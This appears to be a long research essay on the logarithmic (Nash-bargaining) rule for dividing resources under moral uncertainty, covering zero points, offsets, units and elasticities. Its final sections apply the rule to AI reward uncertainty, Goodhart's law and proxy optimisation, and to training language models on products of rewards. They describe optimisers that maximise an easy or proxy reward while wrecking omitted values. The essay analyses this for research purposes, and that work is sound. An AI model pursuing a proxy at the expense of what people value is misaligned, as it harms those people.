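With linear values, none of the four candidate zero points counts the 50 from other donors. The worst the agent can do to B is to leave it with that 50, so gains on B start there, and the split is 60/40. The same is true if the agent counts from doing nothing, from the random dictator or from the proportional split. The 90/10 answer requires a zero point at which nobody funds B, which the agent cannot bring about. This seems a good reason for a donor to leave out other people's spending unless she has a definite aim for the total.

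The candidates give different results when values are not linear. The last column below shows the case where value on A grows with the square root of the money, which makes A risk-averse about money, while value on B stays linear.

| Zero point | Split if both values are linear | Split if A's value grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available outcome | 60/40 | 43/57 |
| Random dictator | 60/40 | 50/50 |
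| Doing nothing (the money stays unspent) | 60/40 | 43/57 |
| Proportional split | 60/40 | 60/40 |

The 50/50 result comes from Lloyd. On A, a certain 36 is as good as a 60 per cent chance of 100, so under the random dictator gains are measured from 36 on A and from 40 on B. A gets about 14 of the remaining 24, which brings it to about 50. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money for being averse to risk. A defender of the logarithmic rule could answer that it makes sense to move some of the last few units away from A, because they do less good there than the first few. That answer is less convincing if the curve describes only how the theory ranks gambles, which Lloyd points out is possible.

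Setting the zero point at the worst available outcome has a different weakness, because an option that nobody would choose can move that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans have moral status or all sentient creatures do.

| Proposal | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
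| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. Without the rat experiments, the worst values on the two views are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease then has gains of 5 and 9, and their product, 45, is higher than that of any other proposal or lottery. If someone proposes the rat experiments, the worst value on the first view drops to −50. Eradicating the disease now has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585, while cash transfers have gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600. Abdullah therefore switches to cash transfers because someone submitted a proposal he would never fund.

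Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst value only among options that no other option beats on every theory, which removes the rat experiments from the calculation. They note that maximising expected choiceworthiness needs the same restriction if the agent sets the scales from the spread of the available options.

Garrabrant's three parameters are probability, zero point and scale factor. He thinks of the zero point as a "default world" and wants it to be achievable, so that everyone can end up at or above zero at once. He wonders whether understanding boundaries might help to find it. The proportional split fits this description fairly well, since it is achievable and draws a boundary around what each theory's representative controls.

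### Does the proportional zero point assume its own conclusion?

In the running example, the proportional split of 60/40 is both the zero point and the outcome of the bargaining. Any other division is worse under one of the hypotheses, so 60/40 is the only division both representatives would accept. Neither hypothesis gains anything there, so the product of gains is zero. A critic can fairly object that the bargaining changes nothing, and that a theory of moral uncertainty should derive the proportional split instead of starting from it.

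Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" the proportional response as a default. They justify this by picturing each theory's representative as the owner of part of the agent's resources, as in Kathleen's case. An owner may use her property as she likes and will refuse any contract that leaves her worse off, so without a contract each representative spends her own share. On this view the zero point is part of the model, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave it free and adjust it to give acceptable results.

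Lloyd supports the picture by comparing an uncertain agent to a society with scarce resources. The society can't satisfy everyone, and one way to cope is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. Similarly, the agent has too little money to satisfy every theory it takes seriously. If its money were unlimited, its uncertainty about where to donate would cause no difficulty.

The analogy explains why there should be a starting endowment, but not why the endowment should equal the credence. Markets work with any initial distribution of property, and most real distributions are the product of history. We need a further premise, that a theory's fair share is its credence. This premise is natural, and the logarithmic rule relies on something similar when it uses credences as weights. But the logarithmic rule gives 60/40 only with linear returns and a zero point at nothing, while the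 property-rights approach gives 60/40 whatever the shape of the value functions, as long as the representatives have nothing to trade. Someone already convinced that 60/40 is right has some reason to prefer the property-rights approach, but can't then use the 60/40 result as evidence for it.

Ownership matters more when one theory is indifferent between the options. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Nets or Wheels, George can spend a few thousand dollars on his dream car or on saving a child from malaria. He is confident in a common-sense morality that permits either, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that failing to donate is seriously wrong. If common sense rates the two uses equally, its term in the logarithmic rule is the same for every division of the money. Only the term for Singer's view varies, so the rule gives all the money to saving the child, even if George's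 credence in that view is 1 per cent. Under the property-rights approach, the common-sense representative owns most of the money and may spend it either way, so George can donate everything or only a share equal to his credence in Singer's view.

### Vetoes and values below zero

An option that leaves any hypothesis at its zero point scores minus infinity. This does no harm when the agent can divide a budget finely, because it can allocate a little to every hypothesis. But when the agent has to choose one option whole, a single hypothesis at its zero point is enough to rule an option out, however low the agent's credence in that hypothesis.

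Abdullah's choice shows how strong the veto can be. Without the rat experiments, cash transfers are the worst option if all species count, and leaflets are the worst if only humans do. Both score minus infinity, so the disease project wins if he cannot use a lottery. It wins even if he is 99 per cent sure that only humans count, and so nearly certain that cash transfers are better.

A tiny change in the zero point can also remove the veto. If he moves the zero point on the all-species view from 10 to 9.999, cash transfers have a gain of 0.001 on that view, which is enough for them to win at 99 per cent credence in the other view. Nobody could defend a zero point to three decimal places, so an agent that finds one hypothesis blocking an option should move the zero point slightly and check whether the result changes. Lotteries also help, because any chance of a better option raises the gain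 on that hypothesis above zero, but they bring back the doubts about leaving moral choices to chance. If every option has zero gain on some hypothesis, the options all tie and the rule gives no guidance.

The logarithm is undefined below zero. Bargaining theory deals with this by considering only outcomes that no party ranks below the disagreement point, which can heavily favour the status quo. In the trolley case, if doing nothing is the zero point, pushing the man with the backpack falls below zero on the theory that forbids it, and so does any lottery that includes a chance of pushing him. The agent must therefore leave him alone even if it has 99 per cent credence in the theory that recommends the push. That may be the right verdict in this case, but setting the zero point this way would rule out any change that some theory objects to.

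A budget can also be too small to bring every hypothesis up to zero. If A and B each need 60, a budget of 100 can't cover both. Stone–Geary consumers have the same problem when they cannot afford their minimums. *A microeconomic analysis of subsistence* (Mitra and Sen, 2023) proposes a different model for people on the margins of subsistence, in which someone who lacks enough food cares only about food until that need is met. An agent could likewise fund one hypothesis's minimum before anything else, but it would have to decide which hypothesis to fund first, and the logarithmic rule provides no way to choose. If the 60s are fixed costs and the agent accepts lotteries, it can give everything to A with 60 per cent probability and otherwise everything to B. A's expected value is then 24 and B's is 16, both above zero.

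### How a 1 per cent hypothesis can take the whole budget

Part of the logarithmic rule's appeal is that it seems to resist *fanaticism*, the tendency of an improbable theory to dominate a decision because its projects would be enormously valuable if it were true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so she spends nearly all her time and money on helping them in case she is wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, that number is only a scale factor and cancels, but an improbable theory can still receive most of the budget depending on where its zero point is set.

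Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 and credences of 0.99 in A and 0.01 in B. With no offsets, B gets 1. Now let the offsets be 100,000 for A and 1 for B. The formula then gives B 0.01 × 100,101 − 1, or about 1,000, which is ten times the budget, so B gets all 100.

The logarithm measures proportional gains. Giving the whole budget to B would multiply B's holding by 101, while giving it to A would raise A's holding by only 0.1%. Credence in A is 99 times as high as credence in B, but that doesn't make up for the difference. B gets the whole budget whenever A's offset is 9,999 or more.

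Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for a choice between two options, which they number (3). Applied to the budget, it says that B takes everything if p_B/p_A is greater than the product of two ratios:

- A's loss when the money goes to B, divided by what A still has above its zero point;
- what B then has above its zero point, divided by B's gain.

In the example these are 100/100,000 and 101/100, so their product is about 0.001, a tenth of the ratio of the credences, which is about 0.01. The condition holds when the zero point is far below the worst available outcome on the likely theory but only slightly below it on the unlikely one. In bargaining terms, someone representing the likely theory would lose so much from a breakdown that they would accept almost any deal.

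Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear whether real cases meet this condition. It seems easy to meet for a small donor who counts everyone's spending. If she is 99 per cent sure that global health matters most, and counts the billions already spent on it, she would give her whole donation to almost any obscure cause in which she has 1 per cent credence. She would do so even if she thought the next dollar for global health would do as much good as the first.

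Three of the four zero points in the literature prevent this in the budget example. If gains are measured from the worst available outcome, B gets 1. If they are measured from the random dictator or the proportional split, no deal can leave A with less than the equivalent of its 99. The fourth zero point, doing nothing, is safe when it means leaving the money unspent, but not when inaction would be a disaster according to A. For example, A's existing projects, worth 100,000, might collapse unless the agent signs a form, which costs nothing. Measuring gains from inaction would then give A an offset of 100,000. With an offset of 1 for B, the agent would sign the form and then give its entire budget to B.

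## Choosing units and accounting for diminishing returns

An agent can unintentionally add an offset by writing log(1 + x) to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The 1 is an amount in the same units as x, so the split depends on whether it stands for one dollar or a thousand.

Without an offset, the unit makes no difference. If a dollar buys 0.9 euros, counting both shares in euros adds log 0.9 to the score of every division, so the best division is still 60/40. It stays 60/40 even if the agent counts A's share in euros and B's in cents.

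In finance this property is called numeraire invariance, where the numeraire is the currency or asset in which an investor counts wealth. Vecer (2026), in *Numeraire Invariance of Entropy-Projected Martingale Measures*, considers an investor who switches to a numeraire whose relative price depends on how the markets turn out. The switch changes the expected logarithm of wealth by the same amount for every portfolio, so the best portfolio stays the same. Exponential utility, another standard model of risk aversion, lacks this property because the exchange rate stays inside the exponential. Traders with the same beliefs who use the pricing method associated with exponential utility can disagree about a contract's price because they count in different assets.

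Kardaras (2009), in *Numéraire-invariant preferences in financial modeling*, argues in the other direction. He requires that an agent's comparison of two outcomes not depend on the unit, and shows that, with a few further axioms, expected logarithmic utility represents the agent's preferences. His axioms also lead to a test without logarithms, in which one option is at least as good as another if the other's expected return, measured relative to the first, is zero or less. For the budget of 100, a division that gives x to A provides x/60 times as much on A as the 60/40 split does, and (100 − x)/40 times as much on B. Any change of units cancels within each ratio. Weighted by credence, the two ratios average 1 for any x, so no division has a positive expected return relative to 60/40. The 60/40 split has an expected return of 4 per cent relative to 50/50, since 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04.

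### The 1 in log(1 + x)

Suppose the agent counts money in units of size u, so that a share of x becomes x/u. Then

log(1 + x/u) = log(u + x) − log u.

The last term is a constant, and the rest is a logarithm with an offset of u. Both hypotheses have this offset, so the offset formula allocates 60 + 0.2u to A, capped at the whole budget.

| Amount of money that counts as 1 | Split of the 100 |
|---|---|
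| 1 | 60/40 |
| 10 | 62/38 |
| 100 | 80/20 |
| 1,000 | 100/0 |

An agent that records its $100 as 0.1 thousand dollars will therefore give everything to A, while one that records it as 10,000 cents will split it almost exactly 60/40.

With n hypotheses, each gets pᵢR + (npᵢ − 1)u, as long as none of these amounts is negative. A larger unit moves money towards hypotheses with more than the average credence. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a unit of 50 changes the split from 50/30/20 to 75/25/0. If the unit is large enough, the hypothesis with the highest credence gets everything, as under My Favourite Theory. The unit has no effect when all credences are equal.

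Economists have a similar difficulty when they estimate a programme's effect on the logarithm of earnings and some people earn nothing. Many use a function that resembles the logarithm but is defined at zero, and read the result as a percentage. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that this reading is wrong if the programme affects whether people have any earnings. Changing units so that every earnings figure is multiplied by a changes the estimate by about log a times the programme's effect on the proportion of people with earnings. If the programme raises that proportion by 10 percentage points, switching from dollars to cents adds about 0.46 to the estimate, which could be misread as an extra 46 per cent. Any measure defined at zero has to put some value on the step from zero to a positive amount, and here the arbitrary choice of unit sets that value.

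Work on fair division uses such constants deliberately. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) introduces a "smooth" version of the Nash product with an extra parameter, because the plain product is very sensitive to anyone who receives nothing. But no single value of the parameter works well in every case. Even with a single budget-type constraint, a fixed value can produce outcomes far from the ideal in which no group would do better by leaving with its share.

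The constant can also make the split depend on the scales of the hypotheses again. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes not having to tune the relative scales of different rewards as a practical advantage of the plain product. Adding the same number to every reward loses this advantage. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) avoids the problem by rescaling each agent's utilities so that its most valuable item is worth 1. Adding the constant is then equivalent to giving each agent a fixed fraction of its best item at the start, whatever its original units.

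Someone dividing a budget could do the same by setting each hypothesis's offset at, say, 10 per cent of what the whole budget would achieve on it. If value is linear, the split is then 62/38, whatever the budget's currency or size. The agent still has to choose the fraction, and 50 per cent would give 70/30, but the choice is explicit. When the budget is finely divisible, there is little reason to add an offset at all, since the best division never leaves a hypothesis with nothing.

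### Exchange rates that differ between hypotheses or states

In the dollar and euro example, the exchange rate was the same whatever turned out to be true. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, study exchange rates that depend on the state of the world. Statisticians usually treat losses as plain numbers, but with such rates, the currency in which they count losses can change the best decision.

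For example, suppose there are two equally likely states, and a euro is worth $1 in the first and $2 in the second.

| Decision | Loss in the first state | Loss in the second state | Expected loss in dollars | Expected loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12 | $0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | $0 | $16 | 8 | 4 |

The first decision is better when losses are counted in dollars, and the second is better when they are counted in euros. Counting in euros halves every loss in the second state, which affects the choice in the same way as halving that state's probability relative to the other's. If the states are value hypotheses, the exchange rate is a scale factor, and the same reversal troubles maximisers of expected choiceworthiness.

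A pure logarithm avoids the reversal. Suppose the person starts with $100 and maximises the expected logarithm of what is left. Because the two states are equally likely, the person maximises the product of the amounts left in each. In dollars, the first decision gives a product of 88 × 100 = 8,800 and the second gives 100 × 84 = 8,400. Changing to euros halves both products, so the first decision is still better.

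Adding 60 to each amount before taking the logarithm makes the ranking depend on the currency. In dollars, the products are 148 × 160 = 23,680 for the first decision and 160 × 144 = 23,040 for the second, so the first is still better. In euros, they are 148 × 110 = 16,280 and 160 × 102 = 16,320, so the second is better. The ranking changes because the 60 is in dollars in one calculation and in euros in the other, and no constant can make up for that difference.

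This can easily happen with value hypotheses, since people naturally count different things for each. Suppose A is about people and B is about animals. Helping a person costs 100, and helping an animal costs 1. An agent that maximises 0.6 log(1 + people) + 0.4 log(1 + animals) has an offset of 100 for A and 1 for B, so it splits a budget of 100 21/79. If it counts the animals in herds of 100, the offsets are equal and the split is 80/20. Without the 1 inside each logarithm, the split is 60/40 whether it counts animals or herds.

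An offset that stands for something real doesn't cause this trouble if the agent converts it along with everything else. If B already has $50 from other donors, it also has the equivalent in euros. Vecer similarly argues that if someone's preferences really concern a particular currency, the dependence of exponential utility on that currency is part of the preferences and not a defect.

The logarithm doesn't remove the effect of exchange rates that vary between states within one hypothesis, because the rule averages over states before taking the logarithm. Suppose the amounts in the table were gains from two of A's projects. The second project would have the higher expected gain in dollars and the first in euros, so an agent certain of A would choose differently depending on the currency. Taking the logarithm before averaging would remove the effect of the exchange rate, but it would also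 override A's ranking of gambles. It is better to specify what is valuable according to A. If that is bed nets, the agent should count bed nets, and the value of the euro matters only because it affects how many nets the agent can buy.

### Counting results instead of money

Taking the logarithm of results instead of money can change the split even when the agent adds no constant. Each hypothesis's share of the money is proportional to its credence times the elasticity of its results, so the agent needs to know the percentage by which results grow when spending rises by 1 percent.

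| A's results grow with | B's results grow with | Elasticities at the final split | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| money | money | 1 and 1 | 60/40 |
| square root of money | money | 0.5 and 1 | 43/57 |
| square root of money | square root of money | 0.5 and 0.5 | 60/40 |
| money | log(1 + money) | 1 and 0.32 | 82/18 |
| log(1 + money) | log(1 + money) | 0.24 and 0.26 | 58/42 |

A common exponent has no effect on the split, because it multiplies every weight by the same number. A foundation that thinks returns follow the same diminishing power of the money spent everywhere can therefore divide its budget as if returns were constant. With other curves, the split can change even if both sides have the same curve. In the last row, the elasticity falls as the share grows, which moves a little money from the larger share to the smaller.

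The fourth row uses B's elasticity at its final share of 18. At its original share of 40, the elasticity of log(1 + money) is 0.26, which would give a split of 85/15.

The 1 in these results curves also has a unit, but here evidence can help determine it. It is the amount of money at which returns begin to diminish noticeably. If that amount is 100 for B's projects, their results grow as log(1 + money/100) and the fourth row's split becomes 64/36. If it is 1,000, B's results are nearly linear over the whole budget and the split is close to 60/40 again. A larger unit here moves money towards B, whereas a larger unit for the 1 in the agent's own objective moves it towards A.

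Leaving out the 1 makes the problem worse. Suppose value on B is the logarithm of money, log m, as in Bernoulli's account of wealth. This value is zero when B has one unit of money, so the zero point is one dollar if the agent counts in dollars and one cent if it counts in cents. The logarithmic rule then takes the logarithm of log m, which gives a split of about 81/19 in dollars and 91/9 in cents. The arbitrary constant in Bernoulli's utility therefore sets the zero point under the logarithmic rule, and an agent that uses such a curve has to specify how much money puts B at zero.

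### Should a theory's attitude to risk affect its share?

A theory's value curve can bend because later units do less good, or because the theory is cautious about gambles. In the example behind Lloyd's objection to penalising caution, a banker has 60 per cent credence that she should donate to global health and 40 per cent that she should donate to future generations. She knows exactly what each donation will achieve. Value grows with the square root of money on the health theory and linearly on the other.

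Using the square root cuts health's share from 60 per cent to 43 per cent if the zero point is receiving no money, and to about 50 per cent if it is the random dictator. If h is the percentage she gives to health, the second figure is the value of h that maximises 0.6 log(√(h/100) − 0.6) + 0.4 log(0.6 − h/100).

Lloyd writes that the worst-outcome version of the bargaining approach, which here sets the zero point at no money, also gives health only half. He cites Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposition that this version agrees with the random dictator. But their result concerns a choice between two options and lotteries over them, whereas the banker can divide her money however she likes. With a curved value function, the two zero points then lead to different answers. Correcting this helps Lloyd's argument, since the health theory loses even more than he says.

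The loss grows with the theory's caution, as the table shows for several curves.

| Value on the health theory grows with | Certain amount as good as a 60% chance of 100 | Health's share, zero at no money | Health's share, random-dictator zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| money | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| money to the power 0.75 | 51 | 53 | 56 |
| square root of money | 36 | 43 | 50 |
| fourth root of money | 13 | 27 | 37 |

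When the random dictator sets the zero point, health's loss can at least be explained by caution, since a cautious bargainer will accept less to avoid a lottery that might leave her with nothing. This explanation makes sense for people who really face such a lottery, but the banker doesn't, because the random dictator is only a device for choosing a zero point. When the zero point is no money, there isn't even an imagined lottery, and health loses simply because 1 per cent more money raises its numbers by only half a per cent.

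Whether that is a good reason depends on what the numbers measure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take them from each theory's ranking of gambles, which they call arguably the most natural choice. They acknowledge that a ranking of risk-free outcomes alone would not determine the numbers. If the square root reflects only caution about risk, the last dollar spent on health might do as much good as the first. The logarithmic rule would still treat it as doing less, which seems hard to defend when there is no risk.

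One possible repair is to convert each option into an equally good guaranteed amount of money before taking the logarithm. Under the health theory, the agent would replace a 60 per cent chance of 100 with a guaranteed 36, while a guaranteed 60 would stay at 60. The agent then respects the theory's ranking of gambles and still divides a safe budget 60/40. This would also work for a theory that gives extra weight to a gamble's worst possible outcome, a kind of theory that the bargaining approach can't handle.

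But the repair ignores diminishing returns even when they are real. If the health theory's values grow with the square root of spending because the first bed nets go to the villages with the most malaria, the agent would still split the budget 60/40 and miss a good reason to move money to B. The repair also makes money the standard of comparison, so a theory's score could change if the agent expressed the same options in hours. The agent therefore has to find out why the values grow more slowly as spending rises before it decides whether the split should reflect that.

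### Stating the measure and estimating elasticities

Anyone who uses the rule should say whether they are taking the logarithm of money, output or welfare. Suppose 1 per cent more money buys 0.75 per cent more of the treatments A's charities provide, and 1 per cent more treatments produce two thirds of a per cent more health. On B, 1 per cent more money buys 1 per cent more output, which produces 1 per cent more welfare.

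| The logarithm is of | A's elasticity | Split |
|---|---|---|
| money | 1 | 60/40 |
| output (treatments) | 0.75 | 53/47 |
| welfare (health) | 0.5 | 43/57 |

The elasticities multiply along the chain, so an agent that measures welfare needs to estimate each one. If a hypothesis is about welfare, measuring money instead is a shortcut that is accurate only if the elasticities are about equal across hypotheses.

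To estimate an elasticity, the agent can start from a proposed split and ask how much a project's results would fall if its share were cut by 10 per cent. If the answer is about 5 per cent, the elasticity is roughly 0.5. The agent then recalculates the shares and repeats the estimate at the new ones. Moderate errors have a limited effect on the split. For example, if A's elasticity is 0.6 but the agent estimates 0.5, A gets 43 per cent when it should get 47.

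A grant-maker can also look at how much more it could fund by lowering its standards. Suppose that halving the good it requires per dollar always quadruples the amount it can usefully spend. The good done by the last dollar is then inversely proportional to the square root of total spending, so total good grows with the square root of spending and the elasticity is 0.5. If halving the standard multiplies spending by eight, the elasticity is two thirds. If it only doubles spending, total good grows with the logarithm of spending, and the grant-maker has to decide where that logarithm starts.

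Finally, the agent should say whose results it is counting. If others already spend 50,000 on A's projects and total results grow with the square root of all spending, a donor's 100 units fall on an almost straight part of the curve. The elasticity of the results she adds is above 0.999. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the effects of Jane's savings as linear for the same reason, since her wealth is small next to global spending on each cause. Existing spending reduces the good each of her dollars does for A, but this only changes the scale, which cancels. If she takes the logarithm of the results she adds for A and of those she adds for B, she should still split her money 60/40, however steeply returns diminish for the world as a whole.

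## Applying the rule to an AI system unsure of its reward function

An AI system that optimises one guess at what people want may sacrifice everything the guess leaves out. This is a form of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A robot with two possible rewards

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. It has 50.1 per cent credence in a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for every turn in the left square, and 49.9 per cent in one that gives 1 for every turn in the right square. It will never learn which is correct. To maximise expected reward, it goes left and stays there for ever.

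Stuart_Armstrong argues that the robot's behaviour is optimal if rewards are linear, even though it looks like Goodhart's law at work. Imagine someone who cares only about the right-hand reward and must choose a policy before finding out which reward will have the higher credence, when both are equally likely to. If the robot always follows the likelier reward, it has a 50 per cent chance of spending every turn on the right, an average of half a point per turn. If it walks back and forth, it is on the right only one turn in four, because it keeps crossing the middle. So this person would choose the first policy, and would object only after learning the credences. This resembles the earlier tie between splitting a budget and drawing lots for it, except that travel now makes splitting worse.

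Stuart_Armstrong then makes the returns diminish slightly. The nth turn in a square gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1), so with natural logarithms the first turn gives 1, the tenth 0.30 and the millionth 0.07. The robot also discounts later rewards. As long as both credences are above zero, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount rate. This is because the reward for staying falls towards zero, while the reward for the next turn in the other square stays where it was when the robot left, so switching eventually becomes the better choice.

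But "infinitely often" can still mean rarely. The table shows how the robot would divide a million turns without discounting or travel costs.

| Credences in left and right | Expected value, linear rewards | Expected value, diminishing rewards | Logarithmic rule, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% and 49.9% | 100/0 | 51.4/48.6 | 50.1/49.9 |
| 60% and 40% | 100/0 | 99.3/0.7 | 60/40 |
| 60% and 40%, right-hand reward doubled | 0/100 | 2.4/97.6 | 60/40 |

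Mildly diminishing returns give a nearly even division only because the credences are nearly equal. With credences of 60/40 in favor of the left, the robot spends about 7,100 of its million turns on the right, and doubling the right-hand reward shifts most of the turns to the right. The logarithmic rule divides the turns in proportion to credence in every row. Travel uses few turns, since the robot can take all its left-hand turns first and then cross once.

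### Turns, discounting and the default state

Turns are the right resource to divide if time limits the robot. Suppose instead that its battery would run out first. The battery holds 1,000 units of energy, and a turn uses one unit on the left and four on the right. The rule then divides the energy, which gives about 501 turns on the left and 125 on the right. A more powerful system that made things out of raw materials might have to divide matter.

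The plan also depends on the discount rate. If each turn's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the rule divides the total discounted weight of the turns. The best plan is then to spend about 69 turns on the left and the rest on the right, because the first 69 carry half of that weight. The robot also has to count the rewards from past turns. If it applied the rule each turn to future rewards alone, it would always plan another 69 turns on the left and would never leave.

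So far, the zero point has been the outcome in which the AI never visits a square. In another of Stuart_Armstrong's examples, each of two squares gives 1.5 on one reward function and −0.1 on the other. A commenter questioned his description of this case as negative-sum. He replied that such terms depend on the default outcome, which he took to be making no effort to raise or lower either reward. He later corrected the post. In a comment he has since withdrawn, he called default states "somewhat tricky and often subjective to define".

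Under the logarithmic rule, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot spends 85 per cent of its turns in the square for the more likely reward if it measures gains relative to making no effort, and 90 per cent if it measures them relative to the worst outcome. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) computes a baseline instead of choosing one by hand. It first finds an equilibrium of a competition between several training objectives, then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the improvements over that equilibrium.

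### Normalising rewards, and what should be non-linear

A reward function that is easy to satisfy can draw resources away from one that is hard to satisfy. Stuart_Armstrong proposes normalising the reward functions to a common scale, though he thinks no standard method is ideal. A commenter pointed out that rescaling a reward has the same effect on the choice as changing its credence. The logarithmic rule makes normalising unnecessary when the rewards differ only by a constant factor.

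The logarithmic rule does not remove differences in how quickly returns diminish. One commenter worried that if the system is unsure how quickly they diminish, the hypotheses with slowly diminishing returns will dominate the average, and Stuart_Armstrong suggested normalising the rates too. Under the logarithmic rule, such hypotheses get a larger share, but not everything. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a party with linear value gets two thirds of a pie and one with square-root value gets the other third.

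Stuart_Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law because they know that their real values are not linear. He then asks, "non-linear in what, precisely?", and answers by considering large changes to the world. If two small changes together leave the world as good as before, making both a million times larger would usually leave it much worse. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both.

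The logarithmic rule is non-linear in the total value on each hypothesis. If one hypothesis counts only friendship and another only fun, the rule provides some of each. But if in fact neither is worth much without the other, that view must be included as a separate hypothesis. Otherwise, the rule will produce a good combination only by luck.

In another comment, Rohin Shah noted that the robot cannot learn which reward is correct, and that a system that can learn should almost never treat its current best guess as settled. The prospect of learning acts like an offset added to the turns each hypothesis receives. Suppose the robot has 1,000 turns and will find out the answer after 100. On either hypothesis, it can expect to spend about 900 later turns in the correct square, so the first 100 make little proportional difference. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the logarithmic rule would spend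 all 100 on the left.

### Missing or underrated reward functions

Dividing resources among the hypotheses on a list cannot help a hypothesis that is missing from the list. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an optimiser that has limited resources and a target that omits some features of the world. If providing each feature uses some of these resources, maximising the target pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

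In Neth's example, the true value of the world is happiness plus beauty, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. The best combination has 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting point with 3 of each.

If every hypothesis on the list is about happiness, the logarithmic rule leads to the same result. If the system adds a hypothesis that only beauty matters, with a credence of 1 per cent, beauty rises from 0 to 0.54 and happiness falls only from 4.25 to 4.21. The total of 4.75 is still below the 6 that the world started with, so the system also has to give the added hypothesis a reasonable credence.

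Stuart_Armstrong expects the credence given to the correct reward function often to be too low, because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses and human values are complicated. If every extra bit in a reward function's description halves its credence, one that is ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's share. He thinks the most important problem in this area is probably that some reward functions are left out or given too little credence. Neth notes that using several proxies does not fully solve this problem, since people may be unable to measure some of what matters.

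### Training on products of rewards

Developers who train a language model often combine several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, in a weighted sum. They usually want all of these qualities, so the weights represent importance rather than credence. But a model trained on a sum can still raise one score at the expense of another. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, uses a geometric mean because with a sum the model tends to maximise whichever property is easy and ruin another.

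In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2B model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. They replaced a positive harmlessness score r with log(r + 1) and doubled a negative one. A larger model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. Excluding ties, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the transformation 75 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons must have been ties, since the preference rate was only 61 per cent with each tie counted as half a win.

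The logarithm seems to have contributed little. Removing it while keeping the double penalty made harmlessness slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better, whereas removing the penalty caused a severe drop in helpfulness. This objective also differs from the logarithmic rule. It adds a logarithm to an untransformed score and puts a 1 inside the logarithm, so the units of both scores still matter.

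Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a purer product in *GTAlign*. They gave each answer a "user welfare" score and an "LLM welfare" score. Both depended on the answer's quality and length, but the first also included reasoning time and the second the form of the reasoning. They trained a small model to maximise the square root of the product of the two scores, and trained others on the average or on one score alone. The product version did best on all four sets of tasks, by an average of 7.2 per cent.

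Zhu and colleagues measured success by the same product, which favours the model trained on it. But that model also has the highest sum of the two scores on all four sets of tasks. On mathematics the sum is 1.03, against 0.92 for the model trained on the average. Training on the average would have produced the highest sum if optimisation were perfect, so the product may just be easier to train on. That would be useful, but it would not make the product the right objective.

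Other researchers use Nash products to combine the preferences of different people. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward for each party and optimised Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) maximises the product of users' expected scores while learning those scores from comparisons between pairs of options. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the product to choose a lottery over possible statements and proves that the lottery is fair to groups as well as individuals. Despite its name, "Nash learning from human feedback", described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), works directly with pairwise preferences and does not multiply rewards.

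### Do people prefer products to sums?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
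| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With a bar chart whose areas represented the sum, the gap widened to 165 against 26. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, participants picked the proposal that both rules favoured in only 56 of 132 cases, compared with 44 expected from guessing.

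The product's choice in this example depends on where gains are counted from. If every group had already saved $30 from an earlier reform and the rule counted that money, the product would favour the second proposal too. The experiment also involves groups of people, who can have claims to fair treatment. Moore and colleagues say the same mathematics applies to conflicting values within one person, but that the assumptions may not carry over.

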